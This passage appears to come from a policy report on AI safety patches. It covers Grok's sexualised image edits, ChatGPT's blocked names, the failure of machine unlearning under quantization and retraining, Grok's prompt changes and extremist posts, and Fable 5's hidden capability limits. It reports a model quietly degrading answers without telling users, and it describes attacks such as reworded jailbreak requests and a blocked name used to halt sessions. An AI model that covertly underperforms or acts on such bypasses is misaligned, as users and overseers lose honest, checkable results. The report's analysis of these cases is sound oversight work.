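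The European Commission opened its case on January 26 to examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before launching them (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Such a duty could have prevented the January surge, because it applies before anyone can misuse the feature. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The case was still undecided in early December.

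The AI Act's new ban applies most directly to the generator. It covers tools built to make sexual images of people without their consent, and general systems whose developers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). For chatbots, the ban applies to the part of the system that produces the illegal images (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*), so a developer can comply without withdrawing the whole product.

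Much depends on what counts as a reasonable measure. Koever notes that users can also get around the safeguards of OpenAI and Google, so a demand for perfect blocking would ban nearly every image generator. A regulator could instead test each service separately with reworded requests and require that few succeed. The Delft figure of 3% would not show whether Grok meets that standard, because it comes from real traffic and depends on how many people ask for such images as well as on how often Grok complies. National authorities enforce the ban, but Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for this in late November, according to 81 members of the European Parliament cited in The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

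X made its main changes within nine days of Ofcom's first contact, long before any regulator had ruled. Pressure therefore worked much faster than formal enforcement, but it left X to decide what to fix. Ofcom gave X a January deadline to provide an explanation but set no test that the feature had to pass.

### Whether X should have switched the feature off

Campaigners and members of the British parliament called on xAI to remove or restrict the feature while it was still producing these images. The case against removing it is that most kinds of photo editing are lawful, and a narrow block would still let people restore old family pictures, change backgrounds and mock politicians. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reported that Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech.

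That objection is stronger against blocking X as a whole, which Ofcom also treats as an exceptional step because of its effect on free expression. Switching off one editing feature would have left people free to post whatever they liked, including pictures edited with other software. X had also offered the feature for only a few days, so few people could have come to depend on it.

Over the 11 days CCDH studied, Grok made about 3.0 million sexualised images and 1.6 million others. Disabling the account's image functions would have blocked roughly one other image for every two sexualised ones, which is very few by the standards of safety filters. In the Delft figures for February and March, there were about 32 other image conversations for each abusive one. The two studies define abuse differently, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough that a complete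 shutdown, easy to justify in the first week of January, would have been harder to justify in March.

When X limited image functions to subscribers on January 8 or 9, it cut off most users at once, and it could presumably have cut off the rest the same way. Engineering time therefore does not explain why X kept the feature running. If X had shut down only the Grok account, some users would have moved to the Grok app or to other "nudifying" tools. But those do not post each result under the victim's photograph, so the shutdown would still have prevented much of the harm.

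X could also have disabled only the editing of photographs of people, while still allowing users to edit other pictures and generate images from text. Users would have lost some harmless edits for a few weeks. X could have restored editing after testing it with reworded requests, from paying and non-paying accounts, on the public account, the app and the website. A test with leotards and transparent fabric would have exposed the weakness that reporters found within days.

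## ChatGPT and named people: blocking a name or removing what was learned

False text about a real person can do as much damage as a fake picture. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It would start an answer, delete the text and show an error message (The Wall Street Journal, *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’*, 2024). Users then found five more names that had the same effect.

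### Six names

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the errors that certain names triggered to a fixed filter on ChatGPT's output. The same names caused no errors in the API, so the model could write them and the block was part of the ChatGPT product.

OpenAI confirmed very little. It said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. A spokesman told The New York Times that the company did not comment on individual cases (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024).

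| Name | Likely person | Known complaint or request |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023 |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him; did not sue |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection lawyer | Wrote in 2023 about using European law to have his data deleted |
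| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None; he said he had not asked for a block |
| David Faber | US television news anchor | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear | None known; OpenAI called the block a mistake |

Complaints therefore explain only part of the list. Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, was not on the list when Ars Technica tested his name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI handled Scorza's deletion request simply by blocking his name. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

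OpenAI lifted the Mayer block by December 3, about a week after the first questions appeared on Reddit. ChatGPT then replied that several people had that name and asked which one the user meant, according to Entrepreneur. The other five names still produced errors. Asking ChatGPT why did not help, because a model has no special access to information about the filters around it. It replied to The New York Times that it could normally mention any name.

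### Other people with the same name

The filter matched the letters of a name, which many people may share. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. Name matching had already caused problems for one David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester. He had trouble with travel, payments and mail for years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the block.

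A name that always stops ChatGPT also gives outsiders a way to interrupt it. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a barely legible "David Mayer" inside a picture of an equation could end a session. Ars Technica suggested that website owners could use a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from processing their pages.

The filter can hurt the person it is supposed to protect because it blocks true accounts along with false ones, including the true account of Hood, which reflects well on him. Turley told The New York Times that it was chilling for academics to be falsely named and then "effectively erased by the program".

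### A defamation threat and two complaints

In 2005 Hood was chief financial officer of a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. He discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. ChatGPT falsely wrote that he had committed the crimes and spent 30 months in jail, in an account that included correct names, dates and places. His lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice", the first step in an Australian defamation claim.

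Accounts of the outcome differ. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, within the 28 days Hood had allowed. Hood told the Australian newspaper The Courier that OpenAI first ignored his letter, then replied aggressively and relied on a small disclaimer on its website. By his account, OpenAI corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when asked about him. OpenAI did not publicly explain how it made the correction. ChatGPT still returned the error about 20 months later, so what was apparently a temporary fix for an old model seems to have stayed in the product.

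Hood dropped the case because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and the changes had reduced the damages he could expect. Wilding (2024), a media researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, notes that defamation requires publication, so Hood would also have had to prove that ChatGPT had shown the claim to more people than the first user who asked.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such requirement and covers any processing of personal data, even storage alone. Companies must keep the data accurate, and people have the right to see their data, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased.

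The Vienna privacy group noyb has used these rules in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, from April 2024, concerns a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts. The second, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. It invented the crimes and the sentence, but correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

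According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT had stopped producing this story by the time of the complaint because it now searched the web when asked about a person. Like the separate list of corrections that Eric Mitchell's group tried at Stanford, web search leaves the model's weights unchanged. noyb still wants the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and it suggests a fine.

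### Where the cases stand

Neither complaint has produced a decision. Both went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because OpenAI's European subsidiary is Irish. The DPC passed the 2024 complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen and Meyerdierks, 2026) reports that Holmen's complaint was also with the DPC that month.

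In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training its models on personal data without a legal basis. The Court of Rome annulled the whole order on March 18, 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, so the Italian authority should have handed the case over. The allegations remain open, presumably for the DPC to examine. When the court ruled, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's first months, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

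The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, adopted an opinion on AI models in December 2024. The EDPB (2024) wrote that information from training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. If someone could extract personal data by means "reasonably likely to be used", the model is not anonymous. The authorities have to judge this case by case. Under the opinion, a model's legal status therefore depends partly on how hard it is to extract the data.

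A settled complaint shows how little a person can currently find out about their data in a training set. In 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data have no index by person. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this will not find everything about someone. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. Because the complainant did not reply to its last letter, the Commission deemed the matter resolved without ruling on whether OpenAI's answer was good enough.

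### Exact and approximate unlearning

A filter hides an output. Machine unlearning is meant to change the weights so that the information is gone. Suppose a developer trained a model on a dataset D and has to remove the part D_forget. Exact unlearning means training again without it:

f_retrain = A(D \ D_forget)

A is the training procedure, and D \ D_forget is everything in D except the part to remove. The retrained model learns nothing from D_forget, although it may still learn the same facts from other documents that the developer overlooked. Retraining for every request would be prohibitively expensive. OpenAI promised the complainant a delayed and partial version of such retraining, which applies only to later models and covers only the verified identifiers.

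Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and adjusts it:

f_unlearn = U(f_base, D_forget, D_retain), with the aim that f_unlearn ≈ f_retrain

Here f_base is the model before the change, D_retain is data whose content the model should keep, and U is the unlearning method. Many methods train the model to assign a lower probability to D_forget while preserving its answers on D_retain.

Researchers usually measure success by testing the model with questions about both sets. On questions about the forgotten set, the model should match the score of f_retrain, which is seldom zero because random guesses are sometimes right. With four-option multiple-choice questions, guessing would score about 25%. A score of 5% would be suspicious, because avoiding the right answer that reliably requires retained information about it. Nobody has f_retrain for a large commercial model, so many experiments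 use small models and invented people.

Holmen's case fits this framework badly. Jansen and Meyerdierks point out that a model that hallucinates makes up something new rather than reproducing an error in its training data. The training data probably contained no document saying that Holmen had killed his sons, so there would be nothing to put in D_forget. A developer could remove everything true that the model had learned about him, but a model with no information about a person can still invent a crime. Training it to indicate when it lacks information would probably help more.

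Unlearning is the right kind of remedy when the model has learned a person's real home address or medical history from a web page, provided the information stays removed.

### What compression brings back

Developers often quantize a finished model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and usually runs faster. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a 2024 paper, reported that quantization could restore knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed.

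*QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited number of values, and the distance between neighbouring values is:

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

N is the number of bits, and w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to the weights to avoid damaging the rest of the model. If a change is much smaller than Δ, the old and new weights will usually round to the same value.

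An example with invented numbers shows roughly how large the effect is. If the weights run from −1 to 1, the gap between rounding points, Δ, is 0.125 with 4 bits and about 0.0078 with 8. If unlearning moved a weight by 0.005, and the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding points, the chance that it now rounds differently is 0.005/Δ, or 4% with 4 bits and 64% with 8. Compression to 4 bits would therefore undo the change in 96% of such weights.

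Unlearning survives quantization better when it makes larger changes to the model's weights, but those changes can make the model worse at other things. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found both effects with a higher learning rate.

Newer unlearning methods withstand quantization better. *KUDA* (2026) unlearned with 16-bit weights, compressed the models to 8 and 4 bits without further training, and repeated the tests. Forgetting scores stayed close to their earlier values on one benchmark and were comparable on another, which covers hazardous knowledge. At 4 bits the models lost some general ability, which may be a normal effect of compression. Quantization is therefore a known way for unlearning to fail, and developers can test for it in advance.

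### What further training brings back

Further training is harder to guard against, because a hosted model may go through it many times. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tested several unlearning methods by training the models afterwards on data similar to the forgotten set but not overlapping with it. Most methods had brought accuracy on the forgotten questions below 40% (guessing would give 35%), but it rose above 45% after one pass through the new data and to around 50% after five. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40%.

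*Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five widely used unlearning methods by retraining the models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and asking about the rest, which came back to a substantial degree. Most models also recovered facts after retraining on harmless data. In most models, unlearning had increased the influence of individual neurons that worked against the forgotten answer far more than it had reduced the influence of those that supported it. In effect, these methods had built a filter inside the weights, which later training weakened.

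Later training can revive forgotten information even if the new data don't contain it. *BLUR* (2025) found that every kind of harmless text tested reversed unlearning to some extent, with a larger effect when the text overlapped more with the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of this effect to similar sentence structure. If that is right, keeping a person's name out of later training data isn't enough to keep their biography forgotten, because biographies of other people might revive it.

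Some of this evidence may overstate the problem. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that the training used in such a test can itself teach the model the answers. It also found that the amount recovered varied a lot with the format of the training data, even when the information was the same. The proper control is to give f_retrain the same extra training. If the unlearned model then reaches 50% and the retrained one 45%, only about five points can have come from hidden knowledge. The objection is strongest for tests that train on the forgotten set itself, like the one in *BLADE* (2026). Before that training, the paper's method scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, compared with 0.83 for the next best. Both methods did worse afterwards, but almost any model would learn something from being shown the answers.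 The test is still relevant to a developer who might collect the same web pages again for a later update.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) has the best results for keeping removed facts from returning. Its method, JensUn, removed facts on five topics from a model. The researchers then retrained the model on two of the topics and asked it about the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Within a single topic, retraining on ten questions brought back the answer to one of the other ten. With a competing method designed to resist retraining, accuracy rose to 58% in a related test. Compressing the JensUn model to 8 or 4 bits brought back none of the removed facts.

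These numbers are encouraging, but 9 out of 60 is still 15%, and the count grew with more training. The samples are also small. When the researchers retrained the model on just two questions, it got none of the other 18 right, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. That may be good enough for general knowledge, but an average over many facts would do little to reassure someone concerned about one particular fact, such as their address. A developer who relies on unlearning should therefore repeat the questions about that person after every update, on the compressed version that users get.

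### Whether hiding is enough

The argument for suppression is that false output harms people when others read it. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the output and believe it. A working filter prevents this for every user of the service within days, while his complaint has been pending for more than a year and a half. noyb concedes that the damage may be smaller if nobody sees the false information.

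But ChatGPT's name filter was a poor example of suppression. It did not cover the API, so other companies' products could still have repeated the claims. It also matched only the name, which a question about the mayor in the bribery scandal could leave out. ChatGPT deleted its text partway through an answer, so users could sometimes read the beginning. A filter that checked for the false claim about the specific person would avoid most of the harm to namesakes and leave the true story available. It would be harder to build because it would have to recognise paraphrases, and like any other safety classifier, it would need testing on variants of the claim and on similar but harmless text.

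noyb's main argument against suppression is that the GDPR applies to internal data as much as to published data, so a company can't hide false information from users and go on processing it. This is a strong argument about information that really is in the weights. The EDPB's opinion supports it to the extent that someone could extract the data, and the retraining experiments show that information can remain recoverable after a model has stopped giving it in answers. A filter is weaker still in this respect, since it removes nothing.

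The argument is less convincing for invented claims. noyb writes that the incorrect data about Holmen may still be part of the model, but if ChatGPT made the story up while answering, the model may contain no false murder claim to erase. Jansen and Meyerdierks ask whether a hallucination counts as personal data at all, and suggest that this depends on whether it reads as fact or fiction. ChatGPT presented the story as fact, so the accuracy rule could well apply to the output even if nothing false was in the weights.

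The better remedy therefore depends on where the information came from. If the model invented a crime, a precise filter combined with web search or better training against guessing prevents most of the harm, and retraining without the person's data might not help at all. If the information is true and private, a filter is a reasonable first step, but the developer should also remove the source from the next model's training data. This is difficult because OpenAI has no index. Someone who wants to be removed from the training data has to supply the identifiers to search for, and pages that mention them in other ways will probably stay in.

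## Patch records: Grok's published instructions and Fable 5's hidden limits

OpenAI never published a list of the names that ChatGPT's filter blocked, so users had to find them by trial and error. xAI was more open about changes to Grok. After an incident in May 2025, it put the chatbot's written instructions online, where anyone could read each edit. Anthropic disclosed a new safeguard when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, but designed it so that affected users would not notice it.

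### Grok's instructions, February to July 2025

In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had thought the change would help. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

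At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the instructions for Grok's account on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The account then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers about baseball and a picture of a dog. xAI called the edit unauthorised and restored the earlier prompt. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change. It also planned stricter reviews of prompt edits and a 24-hour monitoring team, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

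xAI changed the published prompt again in early July. Grok was now to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On July 8 the account praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched it off that afternoon.

According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI instead blamed an update to code upstream of the account, which added a set of old instructions to the prompt. The update went live at about 11 p.m. on July 7 and lasted 16 hours. Engineers ran experiments to find which lines caused the posts, and identified three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep things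 engaging. Together, the three lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread.

| Date in 2025 | Instruction added | Reason given | In the published history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee thought it would help | No, xAI did not publish prompts yet |
| May 14 | Give a specific response on a political topic | Unauthorised edit | No, publication began afterwards |
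| July 6 or 7 | Distrust subjective media viewpoints; allow substantiated "politically incorrect" claims | Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" | Yes |
| July 7, 11 p.m. | Old lines on offending people, tone and engagement | Faulty update to upstream code | No |
| July 11 | Do not blindly trust secondary sources such as mainstream media | None known | Yes |
| July 13–15 | Do not adopt the stated views of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok; distrust web sources about Grok's identity | Grok 4 had searched for Musk's opinions and for its own surname | Yes |

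The date of the first July change is uncertain. A programmer told Fortune (2025) that xAI made it on July 7, while the New York Times dated it to July 6. The public history on GitHub can't reliably settle the question because xAI copied its prompts there by hand, so the date of an edit may differ from the date users first received the new prompt.

### What the published history left out

Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people does not appear in any of the prompts xAI had published. Anyone who searched their history for the cause of the July 8 posts would have found the permission to be politically incorrect, which xAI did not mention in its explanation.

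That permission may still have contributed. xAI removed it from the older Grok 3 after the posts, which suggests that engineers considered it a risk. xAI's upstream explanation is detailed and plausible, but nobody outside the company could check it, and it suits xAI because it attributes the posts to an accident rather than an editorial decision.

xAI's planned safeguards were poorly suited to this kind of change. The company had promised in May to review edits to the prompt, but the July 7 update altered code that added text to the prompt. xAI also said it runs extensive tests before connecting a new model to the account, but this update involved no new model. To catch such a change, a developer has to test all the text that reaches the model, whichever file it comes from.

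Because xAI had published Grok's prompts, Times reporters could test their effects by putting 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using prompts published at different times. By July 11, the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

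Replaying old prompts on one model is a good way to isolate the effect of the instructions. It is less reliable for reconstructing what people saw on X, because xAI may have changed the model since, and the replay would have lacked the old lines of July 7.

Changes to the weights are even harder to trace. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden control. Different search results might also explain the shift, since Grok searches the web. When someone asked xAI to be more open about its other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

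Grok 4, a new model, had been looking up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. No published instruction called for this, and Willison thought the model had inferred it from knowing who owned xAI. A few days after the July posts, xAI added an instruction against the habit to the published prompt, with a comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025). More developers should mark prompt patches as temporary. But outsiders cannot tell from the prompt history whether xAI ever made the promised fix to the model.

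After the scandal, Grok 4 sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname, because it had none, searched the web and found the meme. Willison reported that xAI responded by instructing the model to distrust outside sources about its own identity. By July 15, according to the Times analysis, the company had also brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

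xAI's GitHub page still listed the prompt collection as public in September 2026. But at the end of May, the *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a tracking site, listed the last change as six months old. If that is right, the history contains nothing about the restrictions X put on image editing in January. Willison had suggested in July 2025 that the public copy should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt, which would have prevented such a gap.

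### Limits that Fable 5's users could not see

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with a 319-page system card. One paragraph of the card described safeguards against using the model to develop other frontier language models, for example by building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up developers who might not have comparable safety measures. When Fable 5's cybersecurity or biology safeguards blocked a request, a weaker model answered and the user was told. For requests related to frontier model development, Fable 5 itself would answer, but less effectively, and the user would not be told.

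Willison (2026) quoted the paragraph in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The paragraph listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors to the model's activations, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights. The last two are model patches. Anthropic could therefore apply a model patch to selected requests while the ordinary model handled the rest under the same name.

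Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The average is tiny, but it could hide a large effect on a few customers. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of the traffic, the limits would touch about 30% of their requests:

0.03% / 0.1% = 0.3

Organisations that develop AI probably send far more requests than the average customer, which would lower their share. Even so, the figure for all traffic is a poor guide to what one of them would experience.

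Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to a cutting-edge tool in secret. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote of "secret sabotage" and said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared the limits would weaken the model's help for people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had written that the safeguards targeted frontier language models and should not affect most AI research.

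Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. Making the safeguard visible does not address that objection, and Anthropic kept the restriction.

By June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic had apologised, announced that blocked requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and rewritten the system card. API users would receive a reason for the refusal. The government order took the model offline the following day, so few people can have used these changes before July.

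### The case for hiding a safeguard

In a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

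This argument has some merit. Suppose a filter misses one rewording in ten (an invented number). If blocks are visible, an attacker needs ten attempts on average and knows at once which one worked. If the model always gives a plausible answer, the attacker has to work out which of the ten answers is good. Checking this for code that trains a large model could take days of expensive computing. To get similar protection with visible blocks, the developer has to widen the safety margin and so block more harmless requests.

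But honest users would have had the same difficulty as the attacker. A programmer who got poor code from Fable 5 could not have known whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake had caused it, and might have spent a week on a design that the safeguard had made worse. A researcher comparing models would have measured the weakened version without knowing it. The developer would also have received fewer reports of false positives, because users can't report what they can't see. Anthropic expected very few false positives, but outsiders would have found that almost impossible to test.

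The secrecy might also have failed against its intended targets. A well-funded AI company could run the same tasks on Fable 5 and a weaker model and notice that Fable 5 did unexpectedly badly on one kind of work. An academic group would be less able to pay for that comparison.

Hidden monitoring, such as Claude's background self-assessment, is easier to defend because an honest user still gets the model's best work. Once a safeguard changes the answer, the user should know that it did, though not which words triggered it. Anthropic's replacement follows this distinction, but the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

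### What developers publish in late 2026

The June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 states that the company changed the behaviour of these safeguards. A system card can therefore record a safeguard change, although the changelog for Astra listed none in its first month. But Anthropic replaced the original description, so readers who want the old wording have to find it in quotations, such as those in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A patch record should keep old entries beside the new ones.

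The same card describes another patch. Fable 5's underlying model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its Claude apps, and planned to address it in training for later models. A company that builds its own product through the API has to write a similar instruction itself.

| Publication | What it covers | Would a classifier change appear? |
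|---|---|---|
| Release notes | Mostly new models and features | Seldom |
| System card and changelog | Tests and safeguards at launch, then corrections | Sometimes, as on June 11 |
| Published system prompts | The text of written instructions | No |
| Dated model version | Which weights the customer is using | No |
| Blog post or social media post | Whatever the developer decides to announce | Yes, for Fable 5 in June and August |

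*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a piece by the non-profit The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy site, has the best count of release notes, though it is somewhat old. It covers 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. Only 4.8% of the updates focused on safety and security. Developers may have made few such changes then, or made many without listing them. Anthropic started its rapid classifier updates a few months later, so the count is little evidence of how it records them.

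Fewer developers publish system prompts. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google published none for their most advanced systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The November edition gave the same result for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the model's tool descriptions, which also influence its answers.

Version identifiers are the most likely to mislead. Developers using an API can often choose a dated version, such as GPT-4-0613, and expect its weights to stay the same, but the filters can still change. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier by July and its biology classifier in August without renaming the model. A virology question might also get a different answer because the fallback model had changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The version number did not change until September 1, when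 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 appeared.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that a test of a frozen model stays valid until the developer's next update. For models that keep learning in use, it suggests logging updates and repeating evaluations when behaviour drifts too far. Hosted services already need both, even if their weights are frozen, because a new classifier can change overnight which requests get an answer. The API could return an identifier for the safeguards along with the model's name, so testers would know when their old results no longer applied.

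### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give businesses that build on a model current information about its abilities and limits. For the most capable models, the documentation must describe, where applicable, how the software components fit together, which would presumably cover a safety classifier. These requirements don't include a public log of changes.

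The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply. Signatories update a standard form when information about the model changes and keep old versions for ten years. Those with the most capable models also send the AI Office a safety report, which they must revise if something seriously undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable. A severe jailbreak could do that. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not include the standard form.

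Companies must also report serious incidents involving the most capable models to the AI Office. Under the Act, these include deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under the code, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Fable 5 jailbreak probably would not have counted as a serious incident, because nobody is known to have suffered harm from it.

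California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law does not define that phrase, and a retrained filter around an unchanged model probably falls outside it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and injury caused by loss of control of a model. A jailbreak that researchers find and report before anyone uses it would not normally qualify.

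Neither law would therefore have required a public entry for the new classifier. The proposal on the OECD's site would go further by requiring standard public documentation for all model changes. It would match the amount of testing to the update:

- Updates that add abilities or features, or bring the model to new platforms, would need a full risk assessment.
- Minor performance improvements would need a simpler assessment or none.
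- Regulators would encourage updates that improve safety.

Matching the work to the risk is sensible because developers make hundreds of updates a year, but it is hard to judge an update's risk before anyone has tested it. OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o looked like a modest improvement in personality. Anthropic presented Fable 5's hidden limits as a safety measure. Its August biology update was also an improvement to safeguards, and it let more requests through.

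The proposal uses the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 as a warning. CrowdStrike makes security software, so the crash shows that even an update meant to improve safety needs testing. The developer should publish the test results.

### A record for the Fable 5 classifier

A useful patch record needs ten fields. The table uses public information to fill them in for the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic announced on June 30, 2026.

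| Field | Public information | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, write exploit code; a government order followed | – |
| Severity | Anthropic called the jailbreak minor | Score on a published scale |
| Dates | Anthropic knew by about June 11, announced the fix on June 30 and restored the model on July 1 | Start and end of retraining |
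| Part changed | Cybersecurity classifier | – |
| Version identifiers | Claude Fable 5 | Old and new classifier versions |
| Tests and results | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases; a government body, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards | Number of attempts, results on reworded attacks, regression tests, CAISI's figures |
| Known costs | Blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging | Size of the increase |
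| Approver | – | Who approved the release |
| Rollback condition | – | What would cause a rollback, and to which version |
| Review date | Anthropic promised to keep refining the classifier | A date |

Anthropic explained well why it made the patch and admitted that the patch had a downside. Most of the missing information is what someone would need to judge how well the patch worked. xAI's account of July 2025 was more precise in some ways, giving the hour of the faulty update and the lines responsible, but it also included no test results.

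The rollback field is hard to fill in here because restoring the old classifier would have made the jailbreak work again. Anthropic would have needed a stopgap, such as temporarily sending all code review requests to Opus 4.8. The company would have had to choose one to fill in the field in advance.

The record can list the approver by job title, as long as someone had to look at the results, including any objections from testers like those who doubted GPT-4o's April update, and accept the drawbacks. The review date keeps temporary fixes from becoming permanent by neglect. If the block on Brian Hood's name had been due for review after three months, someone at OpenAI would at least have had to decide whether to keep it.

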